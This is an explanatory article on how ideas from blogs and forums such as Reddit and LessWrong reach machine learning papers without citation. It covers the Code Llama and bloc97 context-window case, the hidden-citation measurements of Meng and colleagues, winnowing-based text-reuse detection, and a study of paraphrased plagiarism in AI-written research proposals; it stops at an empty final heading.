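# Tracing uncited idea flow from blogs and forums into machine learning research

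## What is uncited influence, and where do posts come in?

Uncited influence occurs when one work shapes a later one that does not list it as a reference. This can happen often in machine learning, because researchers read and write blog posts and forum threads as well as papers, but citation customs developed around papers.

A case from 2023 shows how an idea can travel from a forum post to a paper. Language models that year could take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. For Meta's model LLaMA, it was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). LLaMA keeps track of word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates each token's internal numbers by angles that grow with the token's position. A constant called the base, normally 10,000, sets how fast those angles grow. That summer, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed stretching the window without further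 training by raising the base, which slows most of the rotations. In August, Rozière and colleagues (2023) described a family of Meta models for programming in *Code Llama*. They had also raised the base, to 1,000,000, and they tested the models on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. They wrote in a footnote that bloc97 had proposed the approach "concurrently" on Reddit, but their reference list has no entry for bloc97.

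### Grey literature and its channels

Grey literature is written research material, such as blog posts, forum posts and technical reports, issued outside journals, conference proceedings and commercial publishers. Librarians disagree about exactly what it includes. The best-known definition, which a conference in Luxembourg approved in 1997, covers whatever government, academia, business and industry produce and commercial publishers do not control. NUSL's *Grey literature definition*, from the Czech national repository, includes even conference proceedings. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* proposes a narrower definition that also requires the material to be good enough for a library or institutional repository to collect. A good Reddit post would qualify if this requirement is read as a test of quality, but most posts would not if it depends on what libraries actually keep.

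A post is any piece on a blog, forum or discussion board, of any length and by any author. Posts range from hints of a few lines to what are effectively research reports. One example from a personal blog is Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training). The citation entry that Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) supply for *Muon* points to a post on Keller Jordan's website. According to the blogger varunneal, developers have since used the method for the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. varunneal also quotes Jordan's reason for distrusting papers about optimizers: "I only trust speedruns." Speedruns are timed contests to train a small model as fast as possible.

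Reddit is even looser. Its LocalLLaMA board, where bloc97 wrote, is for people who run language models on their own machines, and many of them post under pseudonyms. Research groups and companies also keep blogs, often to explain their own or others' work. In a post on methods for lengthening the context window, EleutherAI, an open research group, noted that two of the methods first appeared on Reddit and one as a proposed change to shared code on GitHub.

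LessWrong and the Alignment Forum matter most for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *A Brief History of LessWrong* traces the site to Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others began in 2006. Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new community blog, in 2009. Activity fell in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 a full-time team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site on new software. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

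The same team built the Alignment Forum, a curated site for technical alignment research that replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) named easier entry for newcomers as one of its core goals. According to the site's 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members may post directly. The forum accepts or rejects anyone else's submission within three days and gives at least a sentence of explanation if it rejects it. LessWrong publishes these submissions without waiting for the decision, and it also carries a copy of everything on the Alignment Forum. The same text can therefore have two web addresses, which makes it harder to count the papers that refer to it.

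The founders deliberately chose a forum over a journal because they expected immediate publication and readers' votes, which the guide likens to peer review, to serve a young field better. Much alignment research appears there, but Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) also gathered material from 14 blogs and personal or organizational websites for *Understanding AI alignment research*. The field may still get a journal, the planned Alignment Journal, which would have an editorial board and philanthropic funding.

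### Preprints, conferences and peer review

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. Most machine learning preprints go to arXiv, a server that Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991 and that now holds more than three million papers. Volunteer moderators check that each manuscript is on topic and of scholarly value, but they do not referee the results. arXiv then releases it free to everyone. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Before that, an email address at a reputable research institution was enough. Reddit requires neither, which is one reason an idea from somebody like bloc97 might surface there first.

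Peer review is the assessment of a paper by other researchers before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, conferences run much of this review. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference, one of the largest, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. The conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers.

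The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) describes the review process. Authors submit up to nine pages of content with their names removed, and the reviewers are also anonymous. The authors answer the reviews in writing, then discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair. The reviewers and area chair then confer in private, and the area chair makes an initial decision with a more senior colleague. The conference publishes accepted papers with their reviews.

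A citation is a pointer in a paper's text to an entry in its reference list. Citation indexes, the databases behind citation counts, use those entries. NeurIPS requires authors to cite and discuss "any paper that influenced the submission." The rule treats preprints and published papers alike but does not mention posts. References do not count toward the nine-page limit, so authors can list a post without losing space, although discussing it in the text does take space. NeurIPS asks authors to leave acknowledgments out of the submitted version, so reviewers do not see whom the authors thank.

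### Six situations that look like a missing citation

A reader may find an idea in a post and then find it again in a later paper that does not cite the post. This could happen in six different ways, which an invented example helps to tell apart. In March, a blogger named Ruth Okell proposes that a language model should get credit on a multiple-choice question only if it picks the same answer when the options appear in reverse order. She calls this the mirror rule and writes, "An answer that moves with the options was only a guess." In November, a university team publishes a paper that scores models the same way but does not cite Okell.

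The simplest possibility is copied wording, or text reuse. Okell's sentence about guessing appears in the team's introduction with a word or two changed and no quotation marks.

The team may instead have read Okell's post, adopted her rule and written it up in their own words as "order-invariant scoring," so that the two texts share no sentences. *Code Llama* can look like a case of this. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on longer context windows, says that Meta's models use "NTK-aware" scaling, bloc97's name for the method, and that Meta called it "adjusted base frequency." It does not allege that Meta took the idea from Reddit. Its authors had an interest in the matter, since two of them give contact addresses that match the Reddit names bloc97 and emozilla. The resemblance is only partial. By the formula that EleutherAI gives for bloc97's method, a window s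 times as long needs a base s^(D/(D−2)) times as large, where D is the number of dimensions that the rotation acts on. With 128 dimensions and a window four times as long, the base goes from 10,000 to about 41,000. Meta chose a base of 1,000,000 and trained its models further, whereas bloc97 had presented the method as needing no training.

Some ideas become so widely used that people stop citing their source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. For example, few papers that train a network by gradient descent cite Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who described the method in 1847. Similarly, if every test of a language model routinely reversed the options ten years later, the team would not cite Okell for the idea.

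A paper can also cite an intermediate source instead of the original one. In June a workshop paper tests Okell's rule and cites her, and the team, who know only the workshop paper, cite that. EleutherAI's post makes the same outcome likely for bloc97, because it says that the method began on Reddit but ends with a citation entry for *YaRN*. A reader who learned of the method there would probably paste in that entry. *YaRN* itself cites the Reddit posts, so the method can still be traced to them.

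The team may instead have given credit in a place that the indexes don't cover, by thanking Okell in their acknowledgments or putting the address of her post in a footnote, as Rozière and colleagues did for bloc97. A hidden citation is a clear mention of a discovery without a reference to the work that introduced it, and researchers have measured how common these are. A Reddit post can also be cited formally. The survey *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) lists bloc97's post as a numbered reference, with its title and address.

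Last, the team may never have seen the post. They had been reversing the options since January, two months before Okell wrote it. This is independent discovery, and the context-window story contains a well-documented instance. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) stretched LLaMA's window by squeezing the position numbers. To fit a text of length L′ into a window of length L, their method treats the token at position m as if it were at mL/L′, so that 4,096 positions fit into the range from 0 to 2,048 that the model was trained on. A blogger called kaiokendev had the same idea. The Meta team wrote that they learned of the blog post right before their own release, and they added it to their references. Their account is credible because the paper also reports training runs on models of up to 65 billion parameters and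 a proof that squeezing is more stable than running past the old limit, which could not have been put together at the last minute. The post by bloc97, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, opens by crediting both kaiokendev's work and Meta's paper as its starting point.

Only some of these histories involve a fault, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

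| Situation | Evidence it leaves | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | Matching sentences in the two texts | Yes |
| Borrowed idea in new words | The same steps under another name, and signs that the authors had read the post | Yes, if they knew where the idea came from |
| Idea too familiar to cite | Early papers that cite the post and later ones that do not | No |
| Credit to an intermediate paper | A chain of references that reaches the post in two steps | Not usually, unless the authors had relied on the post itself |
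| Footnote or acknowledgment | A mention that readers can see and citation counts leave out | A small one at most |
| Independent discovery | Drafts, code or notes that predate the post | No, though authors who learn of the post in time should cite it |

A program that compares sentences will detect the team that copied Okell but miss the team that paraphrased her. Counting every paper that shares an idea with an earlier post will include people who did nothing wrong. Anyone who claims that a paper's idea was taken from a post therefore needs evidence for that specific claim, and similarity between the two is seldom enough.

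*Code Llama* shows how hard it can be to classify even a simple case. Its footnote proves that the authors knew of bloc97's post by the time they published, but not whether they knew of it when they chose their base. They may have borrowed the idea and renamed it, or the two parties may have found the same trick independently within weeks of each other. Meta's much larger base and extra training are consistent with either explanation. Dated records of Meta's experiments could settle the question.

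## How much influence do citation counts miss?

According to the best available estimate, for every paper that cites a well-known physics discovery, about one other paper names the discovery without citing it. Nobody appears to have measured this for blog and forum posts. Citation databases often have no record of a post, so citation counts probably miss more of the influence of posts than of physics discoveries.

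### Obliteration by incorporation

Obliteration by incorporation is the loss of citations to ideas that everyone takes for granted. Robert Merton discussed it in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, though some accounts date the concept to 1949. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, popularized the concept in a 1975 essay, and some people now wrongly credit him with it. People also now use two of Merton's coinages, "role model" and "self-fulfilling prophecy," without citing him.

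Merton also named the opposite mistake, adumbrationism, which is reading an idea into an older work that does not contain it. Anyone who searches old forum threads for the origins of a method could easily make this mistake.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) note in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* that Merton saw the loss of citations as a badge of honor. It is less of an honor if the source was never famous. A physicist who doesn't cite Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity does no harm to Einstein's reputation, because readers know whose theory it is, but few readers could name the pseudonymous Reddit user behind an uncited idea.

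Earlier researchers measured uncited influence by hand, one term at a time. They searched papers for "Nash equilibrium" or "Southern blot" (a laboratory test for DNA) and checked which ones cited the original work. This method is slow and works only for terms someone has already thought to check.

### How to find a reference that is not there

Meng and colleagues automated the search. They used unarXive, a dataset of arXiv papers up to January 2019 that marks each place where a paper cites another work. For physics, they took the 9,999 most cited works and collected the last three phrases before each citation of them. They replaced abbreviations with full names and threw out single words. This produced about 3.6 million pairs, each containing a phrase and the work cited after it.

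They then ran latent Dirichlet allocation on the pairs. This statistical topic model groups phrases that tend to occur with the same cited works, without human labels. They set it to find 2,000 topics, and it assigned every pair to one.

Two probabilities then pick out the useful topics. P(z|w) is the probability that a phrase w refers to topic z. For example, the model put 1,916 of the 1,919 occurrences of "quantum discord," a kind of correlation between quantum systems, in the same topic, so P(z|w) is about 0.998. A phrase above 0.95 counts as a catchphrase, meaning that anyone who uses it is almost certainly talking about that topic.

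P(d|z) is the probability that a pair in topic z involves the cited work d. The quantum discord topic had 9,742 pairs, and 2,091 of them involved a single paper from 2001, so that paper's P(d|z) is about 0.215. Any work above 0.05 counts as a foundational paper, one that introduced the idea, and a topic can have several. Meng and colleagues removed books and review articles because these usually summarize other people's discoveries.

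Finally, they searched the full text of 708,484 physics papers for the catchphrases. They counted one hidden citation for each paper that contained a catchphrase but cited none of the topic's foundational papers.

The threshold for phrases is set high to exclude general terms such as "quantum mechanics," which aren't tied to a particular paper, while the threshold for papers is set low so that an author gets credit for citing any of several early works. Both choices reduce false alarms but increase the number of real cases missed.

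To check the method, two physicists each looked at the catchphrases for ten randomly chosen topics and named the paper they considered most fundamental for each. The program had identified the same paper for 18 of the 20 topics. This is good evidence that it matches phrases to sources correctly, but the physicists did not check whether each paper with a hidden citation drew on the source.

The method also cannot detect the most complete cases of obliteration, where an idea has lost nearly all its citations, because it uses the surviving citations to match each phrase to a paper. For instance, it found no catchphrase for the Schrödinger equation, because authors who mention the equation now mostly cite recent papers.

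### What the count found in physics

Meng and colleagues report 343 physics topics with hidden citations (their supplement lists 353) and 880 foundational papers. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for each explicit one. They call this figure provisional because their method counts hidden citations by topic, and they had to use a formula to divide each topic's count among its foundational papers.

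A few extreme cases probably pull that average up. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 hidden citations for each explicit one. But the trend across topics implies that a topic with 5,000 explicit citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones, or 0.2 for each explicit one. So "about as many again" describes the average fairly but is a poor guess for any particular paper. The papers in this average are also unusually successful, with a mean of 434 explicit citations, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers in the data.

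Much of the missing credit goes to other works. In three of the four topics that the paper examines closely, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another arXiv paper that cited a foundational one. Papers that mention AdS/CFT, a proposed link between gravity and quantum theory, without citing its founders most often cite a review that the founders helped write. Readers then have to follow two citations to reach the original work, as they would to get from a paper that cites only *YaRN* to bloc97's Reddit post.

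The 60% figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Meng and colleagues compared it with references picked at random from all of arXiv, which almost never led back to the foundational papers. Two papers in the same specialty often share references even when neither influenced the other. A comparison with papers from the same specialty that never use the catchphrase would have been a harder test.

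For 78.8% of foundational papers, the catchphrase for the discovery does not appear in the title or abstract, which suggests that other people coined it later. About a quarter have catchphrases that contain a person's name. A search for words from the original title would therefore miss many of the papers that discuss the idea.

The group repeated the analysis for computer science and found 206 topics, including generative adversarial networks (a method for training one network to fool another) and deep reinforcement learning. The patterns looked much like those in physics. But the data come from papers rather than blog or forum posts, and they stop in January 2019, before the boom in large language models.

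### Why more discussion goes with less citing

The most useful number in the study is p(cite|mention), the probability that a paper using the catchphrase also cites its source. If N papers use the phrase and n of them cite the source, this probability is roughly n/N.

Meng and colleagues found that this probability hardly depends on how many citations a topic has (a correlation of 0.016, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). It falls as more papers mention the topic (a correlation of −0.611), and it also falls by about 20% over the 20 years after the first foundational paper.

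Papers probably leave out references for well-known ideas because a reference partly serves to tell readers where to learn what a term means, and it seems unnecessary once they all know. A popular topic also acquires textbooks and reviews, which authors can cite instead, and some journals limit the number of references. Meng and colleagues call this a "burden" of success.

The study shows that citations do not keep pace with mentions, but it cannot separate the effect of a phrase's familiarity from the effect of its breadth. Breadth may explain part of the gap, because a broad phrase turns up in many papers that mention it only in passing, and their authors have less reason to cite anyone.

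### A worked example for a post

Suppose an invented blogger, Ruth Okell, coins the phrase "mirror rule," 200 papers use it, and 80 of them cite her post. Then p(cite|mention) is 80/200, or 0.4. The other 120 papers are hidden citations, so there are 120/80, or 1.5, hidden citations for each explicit one.

The ratio can fall gradually. If 40 of the first 50 papers cite her, p(cite|mention) starts at 0.8. If only 40 of the next 150 do, it is 0.27 for that group and 0.4 overall. Her citation count has still doubled from 40 to 80, so someone who looked only at that would see nothing wrong.

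When there are few papers, Meng and colleagues use (n + ½)/(N + 1) instead of n/N, which keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1. The correction changes almost nothing with 200 papers, but with three papers, two of which cite the post, it gives 0.63 instead of 0.67. Many posts will have counts this low, and the uncertainty in their estimates will be far larger than the correction.

The calculation also assumes that the phrase has one meaning and one origin, and that the index has a record of the post. Suppose first that 70 of the 200 papers use "mirror rule" for something unrelated in robotics. Only 130 papers then discuss Okell's idea, and the number of hidden citations drops from 120 to 50. The 0.95 threshold would probably reject such an ambiguous phrase, but a person who searched for it would count all 200 papers. Muon, the optimizer from Keller Jordan's blog, has this problem because a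 muon is also a particle. The physics study would have discarded the name anyway because it is a single word.

Now suppose that all 200 papers use the term for the same idea, but another blogger independently proposed that idea under the same name, and 50 of the papers cite only his post. Those 50 cite a legitimate source, so if both posts count as foundational, 130 papers cite an origin and 70 do not.

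The most serious error occurs when the index has no record of Okell's post, so the 80 references to it match nothing. If 60 other papers cite the workshop paper that tested her rule, the program would treat the workshop paper as the origin and report 140 hidden citations to it, although 80 of those 140 papers cite Okell's post.

| Situation | Papers on the topic | Papers that cite a recognized source | Share that cite | Hidden per explicit citation |
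|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning, one origin, post in the index | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 70 papers mean something else | 130 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| Two independent origins | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Post missing, workshop paper in its place | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 2.3 |

This could easily happen with real posts, because Meng and colleagues identified cited works mainly through Microsoft Academic Graph, a large index that has since closed, and every foundational paper they found had an entry there.

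### Which indexes can see a post?

Google Scholar is probably the index most likely to include a blog post. Eve (2014) reported in *Google Scholar will count a blog post as an article* that a post appeared on his profile as an article once somebody had cited it. He also pointed out that posts often have unstable addresses and that no one may be preserving them, so the page a reference points to can disappear.

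Google Scholar's software looks for citation metadata, which are hidden labels in a web page that give its title, author and date. Without them, it has to infer these details. Users of the EA Forum have found posts listed in Google Scholar under the wrong titles. The labels take only a few lines of code, and the essayist Gwern Branwen got his website into Google Scholar by adding them. LessWrong users have asked for a button that generates a reference to a post, like the one on the mathematics site MathOverflow. This would save authors some typing when they cite a post, but it would not get the post indexed.

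Other indexes rely more on the DOI, a permanent identifier that a publisher registers for each work with an agency such as Crossref or DataCite. Most journal articles have one, but a forum post normally has only a web address. Rogue Scholar, an archive that Martin Fenner launched in 2023, provides DOIs for posts on scholarly blogs. Crossref registers its own blog this way, as its *scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus* explains. By July 2026, Rogue Scholar held 53,401 posts from 195 blogs (Rogue Scholar, 2026).

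A DOI makes citations of a blog post easier to count, but some may still be missed. Crossref finds a citation only if the reference list includes a DOI or web address and the publisher makes that list open, according to Rogue Scholar, a blog archive that began regular citation tracking in August 2025. By then the archive had found 1,370 citations, including 648 from journal articles, 460 from other blog posts and only 12 from conference proceedings. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, but we can't tell from those 12 citations how they treat blog posts, because the count depends on which blogs have joined the archive and which publishers share their reference lists.

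OpenAlex, a free index that largely replaced Microsoft Academic Graph, includes some blog posts. It showed citations to the Crossref blog, but Rogue Scholar described OpenAlex's support for posts registered with DataCite as limited. Semantic Scholar, an index from the Allen Institute for AI, centers on papers. Before relying on either index to study forums, a researcher should take a few dozen posts that papers are known to cite and check how many have a record with the right title and roughly the right number of citations.

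The page for a LessWrong post lists its pingbacks, which are links from other posts on the site. Pingbacks show what forum writers read and respond to, including posts they disagree with. They are little help in measuring a post's influence on papers, because a reference in an arXiv paper does not produce one. A writer who links every part of a long series to the others also raises the count without influencing anyone else.

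### How often do machine learning papers cite posts?

No published study seems to answer this question. The closest is *De Facto Adoption of Blog and Wikipedia in Research Reporting* (Pusatli, 2017), which searched the reference lists of journal papers in the ScienceDirect database from 2005 to 2016. Business and management had the highest share of papers that cited a blog, just over 1%, followed by social science and computer science. In medicine the share never exceeded 0.059%.

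Those figures are probably too low for machine learning today. Pusatli searched for web addresses with "blog" in particular positions, such as right after "www," which would miss LessWrong, Reddit and Jordan's website. ScienceDirect also leaves out the field's main conferences, and the data end before most of the cases in question.

Other fields suggest that citing posts can become fairly normal. In software engineering, about one in five review studies draws on grey literature, according to a review cited in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025). Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere*, found more than 800 articles and books that cited the blogs of the London School of Economics. He searched for the blogs' address in the reference lists held by Scopus, a commercial index. This method works even when an index has no record of the posts themselves, and anyone could use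 it for LessWrong. But the LSE blogs have editors, and over 80% of the works that cited them were in social science, so the total doesn't show how machine learning researchers treat an unedited forum.

A proper count for machine learning would start with a fixed set of papers, such as every paper NeurIPS accepted in one year that is also on arXiv. The next step is to extract every web address, which is harder than it sounds. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues, 2026) compared several extraction methods on 200 arXiv papers in which people had found 2,338 distinct addresses by hand. It measured recall, the share of real addresses that a method finds, and precision, the share of its results that are correct.

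Searching for links in only the visible text of a PDF gave a recall of 0.24, because many links are stored in a separate layer behind the words. Including that layer raised recall to 0.81, and adding the LaTeX source, the file the paper was written in, raised it to 0.88. Precision for that combination was only 0.57, but many errors may not matter here, since a truncated address can still show that the link led to LessWrong.

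Obadage and colleagues also released the web addresses from 364,744 arXiv papers published between 1992 and 2024. Searching them for links to a set list of forums and blogs could give a first estimate. The earlier *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) collected links from over a million arXiv papers and trained a model to sort them into data, methods and other material based on the surrounding sentence. A similar model could separate posts that authors cite for an idea from those they cite for a dataset or an example.

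Several details would need care:

- An Alignment Forum post and its copy on LessWrong should count as one source.
- Personal blogs share no common address, so someone has to identify them by hand. Many are on GitHub, which mostly hosts code.
- Some references give a post's title without a link, and only a search for titles will find them.
- The count should keep reference lists and footnotes apart. In the 200 papers, 11.8% of addresses were in footnotes, where citation indexes do not look.

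Researchers could correct the program's count by checking a sample by hand. If the program flags 400 references to posts, and the sample suggests that 90% of those are right and that the program finds 80% of the real ones, the best estimate of the true total is 400 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 450.

That would show how often authors credit posts openly. Estimating the share they leave out requires returning to p(cite|mention), using a list of terms that demonstrably began in posts. "NTK-aware" would be a good first term because it is distinctive and its Reddit source has a known author. The search could still miss papers that use the idea under a new name, such as Meta's "adjusted base frequency," and finding those requires other methods.

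## Can matching text reveal unacknowledged borrowing?

Matching text can show that somebody copied wording from a post if the copied passage is long enough and the program has the post to compare against. It reveals little when the borrower has put the idea in new words. Newer systems that compare meaning as well as wording find many paraphrased sources in tests, but those tests are easier than searching the open web for an unknown post.

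### How fingerprinting works

Detection programs reduce each document to a set of numbers, called fingerprints, and look for numbers that two documents share, because comparing every passage of every paper with every passage of every post would take too long. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken described one way to choose these numbers in *Winnowing* (2003), and researchers later adapted their method to arXiv papers.

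The program first removes unimportant differences, such as those in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. It then splits the text into overlapping sequences of k words, so a text of n words yields n − k + 1 sequences. The arXiv studies set k to seven, which excludes shorter stock phrases such as "this paper is organized as follows."

Suppose Ruth Okell, the invented blogger, writes, "An answer that moves with the options was only a guess." A university team's paper later contains, "An answer that moves with the options is only a guess, so we give it no credit." The team's sentence has 17 words, so it contains 11 seven-word sequences. The first is "an answer that moves with the options" and the next is "answer that moves with the options is."

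Next, the program hashes each sequence, computing a number from its words. Identical sequences always get the same number, and two different sequences almost never share one. Suppose the 11 hashes are 58, 23, 91, 40, 77, 64, 35, 82, 19, 70 and 46.

Storing every hash would take a lot of memory, so the program winnows them by keeping only the smallest in each window of six neighboring hashes. The window moves along one hash at a time. The smallest hash is 23 in the first two windows, 35 in the third, and 19 in the last three, so the program keeps three of the 11 hashes.

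Choosing the smallest hash is arbitrary, but the program makes the same choice in every document. Two texts that share 12 words in a row share six seven-word sequences. Their hashes fill a whole window, so the program keeps the same hash from both texts. In general, with sequences of k words and windows of w hashes, any shared run of w + k − 1 words is guaranteed to produce a match. Simpler rules don't guarantee this. If the program kept every sixth sequence, one extra word at the start of a document would shift all the later choices. If it kept only hashes divisible by six, it could leave long passages without a fingerprint.

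Okell's sentence has 11 words, one too few for the guarantee. If the team had copied it exactly into the middle of otherwise different text, the program would still have about a 91% chance of finding it, assuming the hashes behave like random numbers. But the team changed "was" to "is," which leaves only one seven-word sequence in common, "an answer that moves with the options." The program did not keep that sequence's hash, 58, so it misses the match.

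The last step before comparing documents is to drop common phrases, which papers can share without borrowing from each other. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, discarded any seven-word sequence that appeared in papers by at least four groups of authors with no members in common. In an earlier study, *Plagiarism Detection in arXiv* (2006) by Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues, the most widespread sequence was "this work was supported in part by," which appeared in 12,966 documents.

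This filter could hide some of the influence of a popular post. If four unrelated teams copied the same sentence from Okell, the program would treat it as a stock phrase. Citron and Ginsparg considered such cases rare and noted that the papers involved usually contain other copied text.

Their index covered about six billion words with 1.6 billion hashes, used about 12 gigabytes of memory, and could check a day's new arXiv papers in under a minute. Computing requirements are therefore unlikely to stop anyone from adding a large collection of posts.

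### Two ways to measure overlap

A count of shared sequences is hard to interpret without the lengths of the two texts. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* defines two measures that account for length. S(A) denotes the set of different word sequences in text A.

Resemblance, better known as Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

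J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Containment of A in B is the share of A's sequences that also appear in B:

C(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|

Three-word sequences are easier to work through by hand. Okell's sentence has nine:

- an answer that
- answer that moves
- that moves with
- moves with the
- with the options
- the options was
- options was only
- was only a
- only a guess

The team's 17-word sentence has 15 three-word sequences. It contains six of the nine in Okell's sentence and lacks the three that include "was." The two sentences have 9 + 15 − 6 = 18 different sequences between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/18, or 0.33. The containment of Okell's sentence in the team's is 6/9, or 0.67, and the containment of the team's in Okell's is 6/15, or 0.4.

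Containment is a better measure than Jaccard similarity for comparing a short post with a long paper. If an 8,000-word paper included all of a 1,000-word post, the containment of the post in the paper would be 1, but their Jaccard similarity would be about 0.12. A program that searched for high Jaccard similarity would probably miss the pair.

The example also shows why sequence length matters. Changing one word breaks up to k sequences. Here it breaks three of nine, but it would break four of five if k were seven. Shorter sequences can still match after more editing, but they produce more accidental matches.

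### What matching finds among papers

Sorokina and colleagues tested how often matching text turns out to be plagiarism. They searched 284,834 arXiv papers from 1991 to early 2005 and found 17,621 pairs that had different authors but appeared to share at least four sentences. In about half of these pairs, an author of one paper had written elsewhere with an author of the other, so both might have been reusing text from joint work. After they removed those pairs and others that probably had an innocent explanation, 677 remained.

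They read the first 20 closely and judged 16 to be clear plagiarism, a precision of 80%. The four false alarms were:

- two papers by one author whose name had two spellings
- two sets of workshop proceedings that included the same article
- two papers that quoted the same passage from Einstein
- two papers with similar reference lists

Precision may be lower further down the list. Almost half of the 677 pairs shared only four sentences, and a short match is more likely to have an innocent cause.

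Citron and Ginsparg extended the search to about 757,000 arXiv papers, posted from 1991 to 2012. Their study is the best historical baseline for copying between research papers. They sorted each pair of overlapping papers into one of three classes:

- "Common author" means that at least one person wrote both.
- "Cited" means that the papers have no author in common but one cites the other.
- "Uncited" means that they have no author in common and neither cites the other.

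Text reuse between documents with a common author was roughly ten times as frequent as cited reuse and a hundred times as frequent as uncited reuse. About 100,000 pairs with a common author shared at least 100 of the stored sequences, or roughly 35 sentences. Only about ten uncited pairs shared at least 500 sequences. Much of the reuse by common authors was acceptable, such as including one's published articles in a thesis.

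Uncited copying also came from a small group. Of 127,270 authors, 1,010 had an uncited overlap of about seven sentences or more in over 4% of their papers.

These results suggest that researchers seldom copy long passages from other people's papers without citing them. They do not show that uncited influence is rare, because Citron and Ginsparg left out borrowed ideas and any text copied from outside arXiv, such as a paragraph from a blog. Researchers who did copy someone else's text were about ten times as likely to cite the source as not, so most text matches lead to a source that citation counts already include.

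Text matching may be especially poor at finding what influenced the best-known papers. In a subset of 116,490 papers, mainly in astrophysics and high-energy physics, those with more reused text tended to have fewer citations. Citron and Ginsparg also suggest that researchers less confident in English may copy standard background passages. Matching those passages reveals little about where a paper's main idea came from.

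A prominent case of copied text in machine learning began in March 2022, when a team of about 100 people posted a survey of large AI models, *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), on arXiv. Carlini (2022) recounts in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* that some of the text seemed familiar to one of his coauthors, who was reading the survey. It came from their own paper about removing duplicated text from training data.

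Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, then used the software from that paper to look for other copied passages. He already had the text of almost every paper accepted by the main machine learning conferences. He searched for runs of at least ten words that appeared in the survey and in exactly one earlier paper, which excluded common phrases. He found that the survey contained text from at least a dozen other papers. Its submitter withdrew it from arXiv on 20 April, 12 days after Carlini's post.

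Carlini later added that roughly 1% of accepted papers contain a higher proportion of copied text than the survey did. The figure is a useful warning, but it is a weak estimate because he does not explain how he calculated it and it may include authors who reused their own text.

Many of the copied passages named the work they described. Carlini suggests junior authors may have thought citing a paper allowed them to copy from it. Copied wording and missing citations are therefore separate problems, and a search for one can miss the other. Carlini's search also could not have found text copied from posts or preprints, because his collection contained only accepted papers.

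### What happens when the borrower paraphrases

Language models have made it much easier to rewrite a source thoroughly. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether people and software could recognize borrowed methods in 50 AI-written research documents. They generated 36 proposals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and took the other 14 from two earlier projects' published examples.

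Gupta and Pruthi told thirteen experts in language processing to read the documents, presume plagiarism and search for the sources. The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier works' authors to check every score of 4 or 5.

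The source authors confirmed seven scores of 5 and five scores of 4, so 12 of the 50 documents (24%) counted as plagiarized. Including cases in which the source authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. One AI-written proposal followed an existing method for measuring a language model's uncertainty but replaced the term "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph." Reviewers judging novelty in an earlier study had not noticed the similarity.

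The experts did not examine a similar set of proposals written by people, so the 24% has no human baseline. The instructions may also have encouraged the experts to find plagiarism, and the source authors had an interest in confirming that others had taken their ideas. But the source authors did not always accept the accusations, and in four cases they lowered the score by at least two points.

Software performed much worse. Gupta and Pruthi ran the confirmed cases through Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, which identified none of the sources. They also tried OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers, and it listed the correct source for only one document.

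The researchers then ran a controlled test to find out why detection fails. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write disguised versions of 480 papers. When shown each disguised version with its original, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 88.8% of the cases and GPT-4o 89.0%. When the models had to find the original through the Semantic Scholar index, the figures fell to 51.3% and 68.5%. Turnitin and OpenScholar found none of the 36 cases they were given.

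The main difficulty is therefore finding the source. Once a reader or a model can compare the two documents, the borrowing is often clear. Newer models would probably do better at both steps. But all 480 proposals were plagiarized, so the test measured only how many cases the models missed, and a model that called every pair plagiarism would have scored 100%.

### How well can software find a paraphrased source?

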